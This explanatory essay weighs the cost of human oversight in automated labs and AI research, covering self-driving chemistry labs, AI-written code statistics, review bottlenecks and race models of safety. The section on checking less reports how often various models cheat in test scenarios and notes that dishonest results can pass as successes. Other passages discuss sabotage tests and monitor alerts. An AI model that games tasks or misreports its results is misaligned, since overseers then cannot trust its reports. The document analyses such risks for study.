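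A common score is the expected improvement over the best result so far, $b$. For a recipe with predicted result $\mu$ and uncertainty $\sigma$ (a standard deviation), it is

$$\text{EI} = (\mu - b)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - b}{\sigma}$$

where $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$ and $\Phi(z)$ is the area under the curve to the left of $z$.

Suppose the best catalyst so far produces 50 units of hydrogen. The model predicts 52 for a slight variation on it, with an uncertainty of 1, and 48 for an unfamiliar mixture, with an uncertainty of 10. The expected improvement is 2.0 for the variation and 3.1 for the unfamiliar mixture. The laboratory therefore tries the unfamiliar mixture, which will probably do worse than the current best but could do much better.

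People still have to set the goal. Torresi and Friederich note that the standard method needs a fixed workflow, a clear set of quantities to vary and a measurable objective. People also load materials, interpret results and repair equipment. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes nights at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where a jammed rack or a spilled sample can stop all the work. A graduate student gets an alert and may try to fix the problem from bed, using the laboratory's cameras. If a jam at 2 a.m. waits until 8 a.m., the laboratory loses six hours. This delay isn't a capability penalty, because without the student the laboratory would stay stopped.

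### Eight days with a mobile robot, six months with GPT-5

For *A mobile robotic chemist*, Burger, Maffettone and colleagues (2020) built a robot that could use ordinary laboratory instruments. An arm on a wheeled base drove between stations that weighed powders, dispensed liquids, exposed the samples to light and analysed the gas they gave off. Laser navigation brought the robot within 10 millimetres of its target. That is too imprecise for placing a vial, so at each station the robot touched a fixed cube at six points to locate the cube to within about a tenth of a millimetre.

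The robot searched for catalysts that use light to produce hydrogen from water. Burger and colleagues report that it ran 688 experiments in eight days, about one every 17 minutes. They report that it varied ten quantities and found mixtures six times as active as the first ones it tried.

People came in to reload supplies, so the robot had to move slowly to keep them safe. Its base could drive at 3 kilometres per hour, but the team limited it to about 1.1, and it slowed further or stopped if something got in its way. The speed penalty for sharing a room with people was probably small. A ten-metre trip took about 33 seconds instead of 12, but the robot carried samples in racks, so the extra 21 seconds were spread over many experiments. Breakdowns were also rare. Over three months in 2019, the share of samples with errors fell from 1.5% to below 0.5%. The pace therefore probably depended mainly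 on how fast the stations could process samples.

A newer system also automated the reasoning between experiments. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks. The model looked for cheaper ways to make proteins without growing living cells, using a DNA template and lysate (the contents of broken-up cells). It designed plates of 78 recipes each, analysed the results, wrote down its hypotheses and designed the next round.

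The system tested 36,000 recipes in six months, or about 200 a day. The best one produced a standard test protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. In *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), OpenAI says that iteration is the bottleneck in much of life science and that autonomous laboratories remove this bottleneck.

Incubation took 20 hours per plate, and sometimes up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. The search had six rounds, so incubation would have taken about five days in total if the incubators could have held every plate in a round at once. Much of the six months must have gone to other work. The machines had to process hundreds of plates, and people changed stock solutions that the machines dispensed inaccurately, bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and improved the DNA template and the lysate. The system tested roughly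 105 recipes a day in the first four months and 250 a day in the last two, after people had made most of these changes.

Some of that human work was essential to data quality. Early on, repeats of the same recipe on one plate could vary by more than 40%, but after people changed the solutions, the typical variation was 17%.

It is hard to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5. Cost and yield improved sharply in the fourth round, when the model gained access to the internet, more detailed data and the paper describing the previous record. The better DNA template and lysate arrived at the same time. The laboratory's standard protocol also used 17% less lysate and 42% less DNA than the record recipe, in which those two ingredients made up over 90% of the cost. Part of the saving therefore came from amounts that GPT-5 didn't choose, although its recipes still had to produce enough protein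 with less of both.

A program, rather than a person, checked whether each plate followed the laboratory's rules, such as the permitted volumes. Only 2 of 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one, GPT-5 had overridden a fixed volume, and people then added a rule to prevent this. Requiring human approval could have prevented at most two such failures, though it might also have improved valid but unpromising designs.

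### The dispute over the A-Lab's new compounds

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 it attempted in 17 days. Its robots mixed powders, heated them and measured the products by X-ray diffraction, which produces a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Machine learning models identified the compounds in each pattern. A program then confirmed the result by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a calculated pattern until it matches the measured one. If the target made up less than half of the product, the laboratory tried another recipe.

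Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the results and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found errors in the analysis of 35 of the 36 compounds they counted as full successes, and several compounds had more than one:

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
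| No evidence that the atoms had the predicted order | 24 |
| Calculated pattern fitted the data very poorly | 18 |
| Analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Compound was already known | 3 |

The most common problem arises because two kinds of atom in a crystal can either occupy separate, regular positions (an ordered compound) or share the same positions at random (a disordered one). The A-Lab's targets were often ordered versions of compounds that chemists already knew in disordered form. For one oxide of tin, antimony and lead, the two versions have almost identical X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues argue that a good match with the target isn't enough to claim a discovery, and that researchers must also rule out known materials as an explanation.

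The critics had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they don't claim that their interpretations are definitive. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, had already responded to an early version of the criticism with additional data that he said confirmed the compounds. According to Chemistry World (2024), he had "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement", but the aim was to show what the laboratory could do by itself. On that view, including an expert would have improved the analysis rather than imposed a capability penalty.

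In an *Author Correction*, which Helix (2026) dates to January 2026, Szymanski and colleagues reported that they had reanalysed the patterns by hand. They confirmed 36 of 40 claimed successes and judged the other four inconclusive. The confirmed compounds are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues had counted. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 36 successes from 57 targets. They explained that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

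Both sides can be right about many of the compounds, because Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of the target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues object that such versions were often already known. They disagree more directly about whether the X-ray data identify the compounds. In its own check, the A-Lab team found a tenth of the claimed successes inconclusive, while the critics found flawed analysis in nearly all of them. Either way, the correction withdrew the claim that had made the work sound so important.

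The absence of people can't fully explain the mistake, because researchers wrote the paper and *Nature*'s referees reviewed it. Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist, raised serious problems with it soon after publication. Before then, no one who knew where this kind of analysis goes wrong had checked it.

Most of such a check could have been done while the robots ran. An expert who spent two hours on each of the 40 claimed successes would finish in two working weeks. But the A-Lab also used its interpretations to choose later recipes. It recorded 88 reactions between pairs of substances and skipped recipes whose outcome it could infer from them. A wrong identification could therefore distort the choice of later experiments before anyone reviewed it, though Szymanski and colleagues say the automated analysis was generally reliable about the main component, which guided the search.

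People also helped with the chemistry itself. Slow reactions hindered 11 of the 17 targets that the A-Lab failed to make, and the system couldn't regrind and reheat a sample. When researchers did this by hand, they reported making two more targets, which raised the success rate from 63% to 67%. Leeman and colleagues dispute the novelty of both compounds, so this extra human work didn't replace the missing check.

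### Chemists choosing from an algorithm's list

In *Intuition-Enabled Machine Learning Beats the Competition*, Duros, Grizou and colleagues (2019) tested what chemists add when they help choose experiments. The goal was to map accurately which mixtures produce crystals of a large molybdenum compound, rather than to find a single best recipe, so the algorithm looked for experiments near the boundary between mixtures that crystallize and mixtures that don't.

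Chemists, an algorithm and mixed teams each started from the same data and requested 100 experiments from a robot, in ten rounds of ten. In the mixed teams, the algorithm proposed 20 experiments per round and a chemist picked 10. The researchers then trained a model on each set of results and measured how well it predicted 989 outcomes.

| Who chose the experiments | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|
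| Nobody (starting data only) | 66.5% |
| Chemists | 66.3% |
| Algorithm | 71.8% |
| Algorithm and chemist together | 75.6% |

Including a chemist raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points (a penalty of −3.8), or about 38 more correct predictions. This is surprising because the chemists' own experiments hadn't improved the model on average. In the pooled experiments on people and AI, human-AI pairs tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner. The chemists may have avoided this because they could only choose from the algorithm's list, so they couldn't use up experiments on weak ideas of their own.

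There were only two runs by chemists, two by the algorithm and three by teams. All three teams also explored more widely than either run of the algorithm, but if the two approaches were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in ten. The experiment lacked a version in which a program picked 10 of the 20 suggestions at random. If random picks had worked as well as the chemists' picks, the benefit would have come from the longer list rather than the chemists' knowledge.

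The result may also depend heavily on which chemist takes part. *Human versus Robots in the Discovery and Crystallization of Gigantic Polyoxometalates* reports that the two chemists in an earlier test, on another compound, followed very different strategies. In that test the algorithm reached 82.4% and the chemists 77.1%.

The chemists probably caused little delay. The laboratory ran ten experiments a day and waited overnight for crystals, so a chemist could look at the results in the morning and choose the next batch.

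### Expert advice that turns out to be wrong

An expert can tell the optimiser in advance where to look, instead of choosing from a list. This saves experiments when the advice is good, but bad advice can steer the search away from the best recipe. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* therefore calls for methods that add prior knowledge "in a controlled way".

One such method multiplies the expected improvement by a weight $w$, which reflects how promising the expert thinks a recipe is, and lets the influence of that weight fade:

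$$\text{score} = \text{EI} \times w^{\beta/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of results so far, and $\beta$ sets how long the advice matters. Suppose the expert in the catalyst example wrongly dismisses the unfamiliar mixture and gives it a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for the slight variation. With $\beta = 5$ and five results in, the mixture's score falls from 3.1 to 0.31, far below the variation's 2.0. If the laboratory keeps facing the same choice, it won't try the mixture until it has 28 results. The bad advice therefore delays the mixture by 23 experiments, which take more than two days at ten experiments a day but only about six hours at the mobile robot's pace. If the advice never faded, the laboratory would never try the mixture. A program can limit the harm further by lowering $\beta$ when the expert's favourites do worse than predicted.

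Language models can also give this kind of advice, since they have learned a great deal of chemistry from human writing. According to *La Agente Óptima* (2026), they do well at optimising reactions that resemble well-documented chemistry, but ordinary Bayesian optimisation is often better for poorly studied reactions. The A-Lab's results were similar. Models trained on published recipes proposed the recipes behind 30 of its 36 confirmed successes, and those models' recipes worked more often when the target closely resembled known materials.

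The Ginkgo experiment tried different ways of advising on which of GPT-5's designs to run. In the first three rounds, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored the designs. The next two rounds used no scores, and in the last round the researchers graded GPT-5's reasoning against criteria written by human experts. The best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs fell even without scoring. Yields jumped in the last round, but that round also tested the most recipes and could draw on all the earlier results, so the human criteria may not have caused the improvement.

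### Waiting for people, furnaces and chips

Human decisions add little delay when an experiment takes most of a day. If someone needs half an hour to choose the next batch, a cycle with a 20-hour incubation becomes 2.5% longer. The same half hour would double the length of a cycle built around a half-hour training run. By Amdahl's law, this delay will matter more as laboratories get faster. Scientific American reports that the A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, and that the drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week. Even at one second each, approving 2.2 million experiments would take one person more than 600 hours.

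Manual work is more likely to hold up a physical laboratory, because robots still can't do all the loading, repairs and sample preparation. Another technician or a better robot can shorten those delays without changing who judges the results. Better planning can also make up for slow equipment. Torresi and Friederich extended Bayesian optimisation to use measurements taken partway through an experiment, so a laboratory can decide how to continue before it has the final result.

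AI research involves much less manual work than laboratory science, since an agent can launch an experiment and repair its own code. More of the remaining human time therefore goes into judgement, so a company that removes people to save time mostly loses their judgement. Computer chips limit the pace of AI research much as furnaces and incubators limit the pace of chemistry. A day of review adds little time to a training run that lasts weeks, just as it would to a slow chemical experiment.

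Speed may also matter less for the most important discoveries. Andrew Beam, of the start-up Lila Sciences, told Scientific American that intelligence, rather than the number of experiments, limits most Nobel-worthy discoveries. His company develops AI for scientific reasoning, so he has an interest in that view. Ceder says that people who get answers quickly stay engaged and ask different questions. If so, faster machines could make human steering more valuable, although he offers no measurements.

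The A-Lab's mistake could easily happen in AI research too, where a result can fit the expected explanation and a simpler one equally well. The arithmetic gain from the filtered training text was one such result. A researcher could test it with another two-day run, while a chemist may need a different instrument and a purer sample to tell an ordered crystal from a disordered one.

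## Records from software projects and AI companies

AI companies and software projects keep records of far more work than any experiment could cover, done under real deadlines by people with a stake in the result. These records can show how much work people still do and where unfinished work piles up. But they can't show how the same project would have gone without its engineer, because nobody repeats a finished project that way for comparison.

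### What Anthropic counts

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a revised securities filing summarised by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). In the third quarter, the company's average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic says its earlier figure, over 80% in May 2026, was Claude's share of the lines added to its production code. People wrote less than the remaining 20%, because the tracking misses some of Claude's lines and other programs generated some of the rest. Company leaders had put Claude's share at 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. Part of the rise from 80% to 90% could therefore come from a change in what Anthropic counts.

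The figures for output per engineer are also hard to compare. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. An increase from 8 times to more than 45 times in one quarter would be extraordinary, but a few people running many agents can raise an average far above the typical engineer's output. Agent use is uneven at OpenAI, where in mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

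Research hasn't necessarily advanced by the same factor as code output, and Anthropic says that line counts almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. Some of the code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because it would probably never have assigned someone to the job.

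Other estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic are much lower:

| What the estimate covers | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer, compared with 2024 | Third quarter of 2026 | over 45 times |
| Code from the typical engineer, compared with 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times |
| Research staff's own estimate of their output with AI, compared with having none | March 2026 | about 4 times |
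| Anthropic's view of its research speed with AI, compared with having none | August 2026 | less than 2 times |
| METR's estimate of progress on well-defined tasks, compared with the earlier pace | October 2026 | about 2 times |

The third row is the median answer from 130 employees, and Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat smaller. The fourth comes from the company's August risk report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI but did not yet believe it was twice as fast. In the same quarter, its engineers contributed 45 times as much code as in 2024.

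METR's estimate is the only one in the table from outside the company. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica, the researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and they tentatively credit AI assistance with about 80% of it. But the estimate falls from 2 times to 1.4 times when the calculation includes other companies' models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the acceleration is much easier to see once the data include Anthropic's unreleased models.

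Amdahl's law could explain how 45 times as much code is consistent with only a doubled pace. If writing code made up 51% of the work in 2024 and now goes 45 times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole job runs twice as fast. But the other 49% would include training runs as well as meetings, decisions and reviews, and the published figures don't break it down. Only the part that agents could already do equally well without people would count as a penalty for keeping humans involved.

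Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August comes closer to measuring research. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) describes it as one of several measures that the company will publish regularly. Anthropic produces the estimate by having its own models rate how much of the work Claude led. A task can count as led by Claude whether a person approved it within a minute or after a week, so the share could rise to 90% while slow approvals held up every project. A low share also wouldn't show that people were needed, because staff may not yet have tried handing the remaining tasks to Claude.

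### Two rewrites with very few people

Agents can produce more code than a supervisor has time to read properly. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes converting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervised Claude, which converted about 535,000 lines in 11 days.

GitHub rewrote the software behind its Copilot coding agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, from the newsletter Engineer's Codex (November 2026), reports that one engineer drove most of the work, with support from a team. The engineer said the AI cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that the project would once have taken a team a year or two.

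People still decided that these programs were worth rewriting, chose the new language and directed the agents. They can't have checked everything closely, at least at Bun. If the Rust version was about as long as the original, Claude produced about 48,600 lines a day. Reading one day's output at one line per second would take 13.5 hours. At GitHub the figure was about 7,500 lines a day, which a person could skim in two hours but not review carefully.

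A rewrite needs less human judgement than most projects of its size because the old program shows what the new one should do. An agent can run both versions on the same input and look for differences. Research has no such reference because nobody knows the right result in advance. The rewrites are therefore better evidence about engineering work in a research pipeline than about choosing experiments or interpreting them.

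Neither project was repeated without a supervisor, but the records put an upper limit on the delay that supervision could have caused. Supervision can't have delayed the Bun project by more than 11 days, because the whole project took 11 days. The relative penalty could still have been large. If Claude could have produced an equally good version alone in two days, supervision made the job five and a half times as long. GitHub's estimate of a year or two doesn't help settle this, because it compares an engineer using AI with a team without it, and METR's trials found that developers can badly misjudge such differences.

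### How often people step in

Anthropic reports that the rate at which its staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over mid-task fell steadily for a year, including on the most open-ended problems. Claude's success rate on those problems reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged the sessions and counted one as a success only if Claude clearly finished the task without needing correction.

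Better agents would produce this trend, but so would less attentive supervisors. If nobody watches a session, it will contain no corrections, and a judge that reads only the record may miss the errors too. Supervisors probably have less time for each session now. Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer hours in total than its people. By mid-August, the agents worked 3.1 days for every day of human work, and more researchers were running at least four agents at once.

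People at OpenAI still step in during most of the longer tasks that succeed, and agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. But OpenAI's figures leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably include many where human judgement matters most.

Some human involvement has declined because researchers ask for it less often. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help colleagues whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026, while staff reported that agents were very good at this troubleshooting, and one team ended its sessions to work on other system improvements. Researchers who ask an agent don't have to wait for a colleague, so getting help from people probably took longer. OpenAI gives no figures comparing the quality of agents' fixes with that of colleagues' fixes.

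Review is harder to replace, and it can't have kept pace with the amount of code. Suppose that in 2024 an engineer spent an hour a day reading colleagues' changes. Reading 45 times as much code at the same pace would take 45 hours a day. An engineer who did nothing else for eight hours could spend at most 18% as long on each line. The rest of the software industry may face a similar problem. Developers recorded about a billion code changes on GitHub in 2025, but by mid-2026 they were recording 275 million a week.

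Anthropic has responded by having Claude review every proposed change before it enters the codebase. The company estimates that this would have caught a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed those bugs, so the estimate is good evidence for adding an automated reviewer. It is much weaker evidence for removing human reviewers, because the analysis didn't include the bugs that people caught, and Claude might have missed some of those.

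### Security flaws waiting for repair

In software security, a human step already limits progress. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model to find weaknesses in important software. It says that the model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks, and that the bottleneck moved from finding flaws to repairing them.

Repairs are far behind discoveries. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the 5,083 had a recorded fix. The true share may be higher if the ledger is out of date, and the totals don't show how long each flaw has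 waited.

A maintainer has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, write or check a repair, and make sure it doesn't break anything else. Agents could probably write many repairs within days. If they also released the repairs without review, the backlog would shrink quickly, but a bad repair could disable the software or introduce a new vulnerability. The backlog shows that people are slowing this process down. To know whether removing people would help, someone would have to measure how often unreviewed repairs were wrong.

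The order of repairs may matter as much as the speed. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of all the flaws recorded in 2026, according to a November report by the French site Clubic that cites VulnCheck. If the same share applied to the ledger, attackers would exploit about 71 of its flaws, fewer than the 217 that maintainers have already fixed. A person who could pick out the dangerous flaws would prevent more harm than a faster process that fixed flaws in random order. The ledger's flaws may be more serious than average, though, and nobody can reliably predict which ones attackers will exploit.

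People can also repair more flaws when an organisation provides enough staff and tools. Krebs on Security reported in October 2026 that Microsoft had fixed over 1,400 flaws that month, more than in any earlier full year. Microsoft controls its own code and pays its own staff, whereas many maintainers receive unsolicited outside reports. An AI company reviewing its own research is in a position more like Microsoft's, so it could hire more reviewers before concluding that it has to do without them.

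### The cost of checking less

A company that checks its agents' work less relies more on them to report it honestly, and models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 25 test scenarios. The last column below assumes that a project uses ten results in a row and that each has the same independent chance of involving cheating.

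| Model | Runs with cheating | Chance that none of ten runs involves cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 43% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 0.08% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 0.005% |

Even at a rate of 4.1%, a chain of ten unchecked results would have about a one in three chance of including a dishonest one. Rates in ordinary research may differ from those in Gray Swan's scenarios. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on alignment failures, the confirmed rate was 2.4%, which excludes anything the monitor missed.

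These differences could decide whether the same review is a penalty. In a pipeline with no other failures, a reviewer who found and corrected every case of cheating by Gemini 3.8 Flash would raise the share of honest results from 37.2% to 100%, a factor of 2.7. By the break-even rule, the review would save time even if it made each cycle two and a half times as long. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the share would rise only from 99.2% to 100%, so the review would save time only if it added less than 1% to the cycle. If a company switched from the first model to the second, the same approval gate could go from saving time to losing it.

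However, the rule is less reliable for cheating, because a dishonest result can look like a success. With Astra, a reviewer would find a dishonest result only about once in 125 runs, but missing it could waste the company's next month of experiments if they were based on that result.

### Measurements that would reveal a penalty

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Several measure how far automation has gone, for example by tracking the number of researchers a company employs or the share of its research budget spent on computing. These can't show whether there is a penalty for keeping humans involved, because a company that halves its research staff may have found that the work goes better with fewer people, or only that it costs less.

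Five of the other metrics would provide part of the answer:

| Metric | What it would show | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with people, AI, and both together | The penalty on the tasks tested | Whether it is the same in everyday work |
| Time tracking for researchers | Hours spent reviewing and directing AI | Time that projects spend waiting for a person |
| Defects in AI output, by level of review | How many errors remain after each kind of review | Whether the harder work got more review |
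| Tests with an agent told to sabotage research | How much sabotage the oversight catches | How often agents would attempt it unprompted |
| Lists of what agents may do without approval | Where the approval gates are | How long each gate takes and what it catches |

Trials would be the most direct measure, but companies could learn a lot by combining time tracking with defect records. Software would sort a researcher's activity into categories such as writing code or reviewing an agent's output. For the defect records, a company would randomly sample code changes, analyses and training logs, and note what review each had received, which defects emerged, how serious they were and when someone found them.

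Even together, these two metrics could give the wrong answer. If a result waited four hours for a reviewer to become free and the reviewer then read it in twenty minutes, time tracking would record only the twenty minutes. The company would also have to log when each result arrived for review and when its review ended.

A more serious problem is that staff review risky work more. Suppose 10% of risky changes contain a defect and reviewers catch half of these defects, while 2% of routine changes contain a defect and nobody reviews routine changes. The records would show defects in 5% of reviewed changes and 2% of unreviewed ones. Review would appear to make code worse, although it had halved the number of defects in the risky changes.

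To separate the effect of review from the riskiness of the changes, the company would have to decide at random which changes get a full review. Taking a random sample of the changes wouldn't be enough, because the reviewed changes in the sample would still be the riskier ones. The company could safely randomize reviews among changes it already considers low-risk, then compare how long the two groups took and how many defects turned up later. These differences would measure how much delay full review causes and how many defects it prevents.

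Chan and colleagues expect the defect records to take more effort than any other metric they recommend for tracking oversight. Defects in code are fairly easy to define, but reasonable people can disagree about whether a scientific analysis is flawed, and its errors may come to light only years later. Companies may also hesitate to publish what they find, because evidence that people still improve the work could undermine the marketing of AI agents, and evidence that agents do better alone could alarm the public.

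## What a penalty would mean for oversight under competition

Suppose one AI company is three months ahead of its only rival. It keeps human oversight that slows its research by 20%, while the rival has no such oversight and works at full speed. The leader then makes 0.8 months of progress each month, so its lead shrinks by 0.2 months each month and is gone after 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15 months. If the oversight slows the leader by only 5%, the lead lasts 60 months.

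The slowdown may grow over time, because a fixed human step takes up a larger share of a research cycle as the machine work gets faster. If the slowdown starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point a month, the lead lasts 20 months, compared with 60 if it stays at 5%. A company that can easily maintain oversight this year may therefore find it hard to do so next year.

A single pause reduces a lead much less than a permanent slowdown does. Stopping all research for two weeks uses up about as much of the lead as 2.3 months of oversight at a 20% penalty, but the loss from the pause stops growing once research resumes.

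The calculation also assumes that the rival's pace doesn't depend on the leader's. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower progress in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil (use as teachers for their own models) and worse methods to steal. If the rival slows by half as much as the leader, the lead lasts 30 months instead of 15. Working without oversight may also slow the rival. If the rival loses one month a year to mistakes that a reviewer would have caught, the lead lasts almost 26 months.

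### A race that rewards cutting safety

So far this section has assumed that the rival works without oversight. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would choose if each wanted to be the first to build a very powerful AI system.

In the model, each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of $c - s$ wins the race. The winner's system works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losing teams' safety levels.

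A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with $e = 0$ doesn't mind who wins, while one with $e = 1$ considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning in place of a rival is worth $se$, because the system works with probability $s$ and the team values its own success $e$ more than the rival's. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by $\varepsilon$ in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

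$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses full safety. But with five teams, $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the race ends in disaster 80% of the time. All five would be better off if everyone chose full safety, since each would still win one race in five and no race would end in disaster.

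Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones cut safety more to compensate. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by $e$, up to a maximum of 1, so a team that loses its lead can no longer be as careful. For example, if $e = 0.5$ and the leader is 0.2 ahead, it can choose a safety level of 0.4. The second team could overtake it only by dropping to 0.2. Winning at that level would be worth 0.2 to the second team, which is no more than it gets by letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5).

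The chance of disaster in each version follows from their formulas. These figures use $\mu = 1$:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than safety cuts. With $\mu = 6$ and $e = 0.5$, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be a weak team that took big risks. Ignorance is safest throughout the table, but whether public knowledge is safer than private knowledge depends on the enmity and on how much capability matters.

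The original model fixes the price of safety, since giving up one unit of safety always gains one unit of score. To see what a capability penalty does, we can change the score to $c - ks$, where $k$ is the penalty for full safety. In the version where nobody knows anything, the chosen safety level becomes

$$s = \frac{\mu}{k\,e\,n}$$

With five teams, $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, halving the penalty from 1 to 0.5 doubles the safety level from 0.2 to 0.4. Halving the enmity or the number of teams would have the same effect. At a penalty of 0.2 or less, every team chooses full safety. If the penalty is negative, cutting safety lowers a team's score, so no team has a competitive reason to cut it.

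These percentages are not forecasts. The model has one race with one winner, and no customers, courts or regulators. It assumes that every team knows exactly how dangerous its choice is and that all teams have the same enmity. Real companies release several AI models a year and can become more careful after seeing a rival's accident. But a company that underestimates the danger would cut safety more than the model predicts.

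### The safety tax

AI safety researchers use the terms "safety tax" and "alignment tax" for the extra resources and lost performance involved in building and using a safe system instead of a less safe one. ("Alignment" means making an AI system behave as people intend.) The capability penalty for human oversight is one part of this tax. Other parts include the computing power that automatic monitors use, the work of securing test environments, and the money spent on models that never reach customers.

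OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a rare estimate of part of the penalty. Automatic monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If those models account for half of a company's research computing, the same research needs 10% more computing in total, so a company with a fixed number of chips can run about 9% fewer experiments. This loss is significant, but more chips could make up for it.

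People step in only after the monitoring system raises an alert. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Work continues during those 30 minutes, so a false alarm recognised in that time causes no delay. If a two-week training run sets off ten alerts and staff pause it for 12 hours after one of them, the run takes 3.6% longer. Requiring approval before every experiment would be safer against some failures, since damage can happen within half an hour, but it would take much more time.

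The security work seems to have set back research more than the human checks did. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" to its research from moving experiments into better protected environments. In mid-August 2026, many Astra experiments still hadn't been moved, and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold while it gathered more evidence about how the model would behave. A company that blamed human reviewers for all of these setbacks would overestimate the penalty for keeping them.

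### What the size of the penalty changes

If people make the research faster or better overall, a company that removes them falls behind. Weston and Foerster expect this to hold while AI is immature, and the gain from expert advice at six stages of AutoResearchClaw fits their view. Competition would then keep people involved without a law requiring it, but only in the roles where they help and only for as long as they do.

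If the penalty is small but positive, whether companies keep oversight depends more on outside pressure. Suppose oversight costs a company $50 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $2 billion accident from 4% to 1%. That prevents $60 million of expected damage a year, so a company that has to pay for all the damage should keep the oversight. If the company pays for only half, oversight saves it $30 million, which is less than the oversight costs. Making developers fully liable would change the decision without any change to the oversight itself.

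Customers and reputation can help in a similar way. A bank may pay more for a model from a company that checks its work. But customers see the finished product and learn little about the research behind it unless something goes badly wrong in public. A company could reassure them by reviewing its releases carefully while removing people from its internal experiments.

When the penalty is large and growing, a company that keeps humans involved while its competitors don't will fall behind. A rule that applies to everyone removes most of this disadvantage. In the opening example, if both companies accept a 20% slowdown, the leader stays ahead.

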